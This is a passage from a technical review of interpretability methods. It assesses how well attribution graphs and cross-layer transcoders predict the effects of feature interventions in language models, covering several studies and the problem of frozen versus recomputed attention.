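In the case studies of Ameisen and colleagues, the downstream effects of interventions mostly matched the graphs. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". On the Michael Jordan prompt, removing either the Jordan features or the sport features strongly affected the "basketball" logit but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected of two parallel routes.

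When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and the final digit was what 9 plus 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given a final digit of 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

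These tests were fairly lenient. The researchers usually changed a group of related features together and checked only the direction of the response. On the acronym prompt, they chose each group's end layer to give the largest drop in the logit. The strength of the change also varied. Reversing the single feature that promotes an A in second place barely affected the output, but multiplying it by −5 had an effect.

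They often needed such strong factors to change the model's answer. They suspect that even when the features play the expected roles, intervening on them captures only part of the mechanism. This is plausible because part of each MLP's output is in the error terms, which the intervention doesn't change. But it also means a change in the answer under strong steering doesn't confirm the size of an edge.

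Hanna and Ameisen separated direct from indirect effects in their study of Qwen-3 models. Their main dataset had 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "a" or "an". They used a simple rule to identify the features that represented the coming noun. They set these features to zero where a model had predicted the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had predicted the wrong one.

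Removing the noun features reduced the probability of the correct article, and strengthening them raised it, but almost only on nouns that take "an". Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Freezing all the model's other features left only the direct effects of strengthening the noun features. The benefit then disappeared, and strengthening them did harm about as often as good.

The direct edges from "accountant" features to "an" therefore can't fully explain the result. Much of the effect seems to pass through features that promote "a" or "an", as it does in the graphs. This is better evidence than confirming a direct edge, because freezing the intermediate features could have left the effect unchanged, which would have contradicted the graphs.

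Other tests remove whole sets of features. Palit and colleagues compared graphs for a model's next word with graphs for the score of a linear probe. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the features found only in the next-word graph changed that word in every toxicity test, but the average toxicity score fell only from 102.5 to 101.8. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average score to 41.3 and left the word unchanged.

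The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features changed the next word in 25% of cases in Gemma and left the truthfulness score almost unchanged in Llama-3.2-1B. Even a clean result would show only that the graphs had found features that matter to their targets. A set of features can matter as a whole even if many of the edges between them have the wrong size.

### Ranking effects on 20 prompts

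Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test. They removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the activations of the downstream features. The patching range covered the removed feature's layer and the next two. They compared each downstream feature's response with the removed feature's influence on it in the graph.

Influence combines direct edges with longer chains. To compute it, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide each target's incoming edges by their total, so that they become shares. Putting these shares in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target, gives

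$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

where the first term contains the direct edges, the second contains chains of two edges, and so on. If feature $i$ supplies 10% of the input to $j$ and 50% of the input to $k$, and $k$ supplies 40% of the input to $j$, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$.

The Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect, which compares their rankings, was 0.72. In the plotted examples, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

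This is good evidence that influence helps to find the features that matter, but much weaker evidence about individual edges. Influence has no sign, and the researchers took the absolute value of each response, so a source that suppressed a target it should have excited would still count as a success. The ranking could also be correct even if the sizes were wrong. And some of the agreement must come from direct edges, which were almost certain to pass because attention was frozen in these runs.

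A related test on 20 prompts suggests that the longer chains help predict a feature's effect on the output. The test measured how much removing a feature changed the next-token probabilities. The best predictor was the feature's influence on the output, which includes the longer chains, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. If the chains were mostly spurious, we would not expect including them to improve on the direct edges.

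Some papers report a graph's replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that comes from token embeddings rather than error nodes. Draye and colleagues, for example, report about 0.8 for the cross-layer transcoders they trained with CLT-Forge on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is useful for comparing transcoders, but it is computed from the graph alone, so a high score doesn't show that the original model would respond to an intervention as the graph implies.

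### Comparing the local model with the original

The local replacement model matches the original on the unmodified prompt by construction, so the two can differ only after an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues made the same intervention on both models at a single token position. They changed an upstream feature in some runs and added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream in others. For each model, they subtracted the activations of the unmodified run, then compared the net changes at each later layer.

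One layer after the intervention, the net changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because the squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 is $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length. The local model therefore captures most of the immediate response, but with a substantial error.

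The error grows with every layer. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the cause is the fixed normalisation denominators. In the original model, these grow with the stream vector and limit the change.

The problem persisted with ordinary one-layer transcoders. Their cosine similarities were broadly similar to those of the cross-layer version. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but then grew slightly faster in the largest models.

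In these experiments, the researchers froze the attention patterns in the original model as well as in the local one. We can see what this leaves out by splitting the total error of the local model. Let $\Delta_{\text{local}}$ be the change in the local model, $\Delta_{\text{frozen}}$ the change in the original with its attention frozen, and $\Delta_{\text{live}}$ the change in the original when it recomputes its attention:

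$$\Delta_{\text{live}} - \Delta_{\text{local}} = (\Delta_{\text{live}} - \Delta_{\text{frozen}}) + (\Delta_{\text{frozen}} - \Delta_{\text{local}}).$$

The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 measure only the second bracket, which comes from the transcoders and the fixed denominators. The first bracket is the error from freezing attention, and it could be large even if both models agreed perfectly in this experiment. The correlation of 0.72 has the same limitation.

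### Recovering a known mechanism

A different kind of check is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a later year. An earlier study had explained this behavior at the level of neurons and found that the MLP in layer 10 is important.

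Dunefsky and colleagues first traced a single prompt. The strongest paths ran from features in early layers, through head 1 in layer 9, to features of the layer-10 MLP, which agrees with the earlier study. They then ran all 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799 and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. The strongest connections to these features through this head came from layer-0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this match is unlikely to be an accident.

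The layer-10 features also had sensible effects on the output. The three with the most varied activations each responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow them. Together, features like these could produce a "greater than" rule without any single feature comparing two numbers.

To compare the feature-level account with the neuron-level one, the researchers ranked the 100 layer-10 features and the 100 layer-10 neurons that varied most across the prompts. They kept the top $k$ of each kind, set the rest to zero, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, though the transcoder never recovered all of it.

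Performance dropped sharply when they included the 24th feature, which promotes all two-digit years about equally, so they also plotted the results without it. This is a reasonable way to understand the drop, but because they decided to do it after seeing the result, the curve that includes the feature is the fairer comparison.

The ablations tested how the layer-10 MLP features affect the answer. They did not test the edges through the attention head, because the researchers never blocked what the number features send through it. The evidence for those edges is their agreement with the earlier study and the clear pattern in their sources. This evidence has some weight, because a faulty method could easily have pointed to a different head or to unrelated tokens.

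The same mechanism has served as a check on cross-layer transcoders. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the method of Ameisen and colleagues. Draye and colleagues identify the mechanism as "greater than" and list the replication among the few published applications of these transcoders. Because the mechanism is already known, the graph can be checked against an answer that doesn't come from the graph itself. Still, two methods can agree on which parts of a circuit are important but disagree about how much each part contributes.

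### What happens when attention can respond

The "Aunt Sally" experiment of Kamath and colleagues compares frozen and live attention directly. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads when the other heads' attention patterns were live, and less than half as many when those patterns were frozen.

Later heads may compensate when an earlier head is removed, which is called a "hydra head" effect. If one head supplies 6 units of a target's pre-activation, and a later head responds to its loss by supplying 4, a test with frozen attention would measure a drop of 6, while the real model would show a drop of 2. The edge would correctly describe the original run but overestimate the effect of removing the head.

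Compensation makes frozen tests overstate how much the model depends on a feature or head. Frozen tests can also understate it. In the earlier two-position example, a frozen test would show no effect from removing feature $u$, although the real drop is 1.58. We therefore can't correct frozen results by scaling them by a standard amount.

The comparison by Kamath and colleagues is suggestive but narrow. It covers one prompt and counts the heads they had to change, not how far any target feature moved. They also intervened on the heads' keys rather than on the source of an ordinary edge. They leave a more detailed study of the compensation to future work.

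Hanna and Ameisen's rhyming experiments give some evidence about edges when the attention pattern can change. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete couplets such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for which the 14-billion-parameter model produced "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In its graph, features for the "-ayed" sound at the end of the first line activate similar features in the second line. Attention heads must carry this effect between the lines. Because the model generates the second line during the experiment, it must compute new attention weights for each new token.

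The researchers multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. The heads can therefore carry rhyme information forward even when the attention pattern isn't held fixed. However, such strong steering does little to test whether the edges had the right size.

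A second experiment points to an effect that the graph leaves out. The end of the first line also activates features that mark the end of a line of poetry. For each model, the researchers took up to 100 couplets it had originally rhymed and multiplied these features by −5 at the end of the first line. In all but the smallest model, the share of successful rhymes fell from 100% to below 20%, and the new lines still read fluently.

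Hanna and Ameisen think these features work through the keys, by helping later tokens attend to the rhyme. But they changed the features wherever the model used them, not only in the keys, so some of the damage may have come from effects outside the keys. Kamath and colleagues' key-only intervention better isolates the keys' effect.

None of these studies makes the same change to a large sample of source features with attention frozen and with attention recomputed, then compares how the targets respond. The 20-prompt test of Ameisen and colleagues could be extended to do this with one more forward pass for each removed feature, in which the model recomputes its attention. The difference between the two responses would measure how much freezing attention alters the measured effect for each pair of features. The extra pass would also be a stricter test of a direct edge, because the target's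 response no longer follows from the edge's formula when attention is recomputed.
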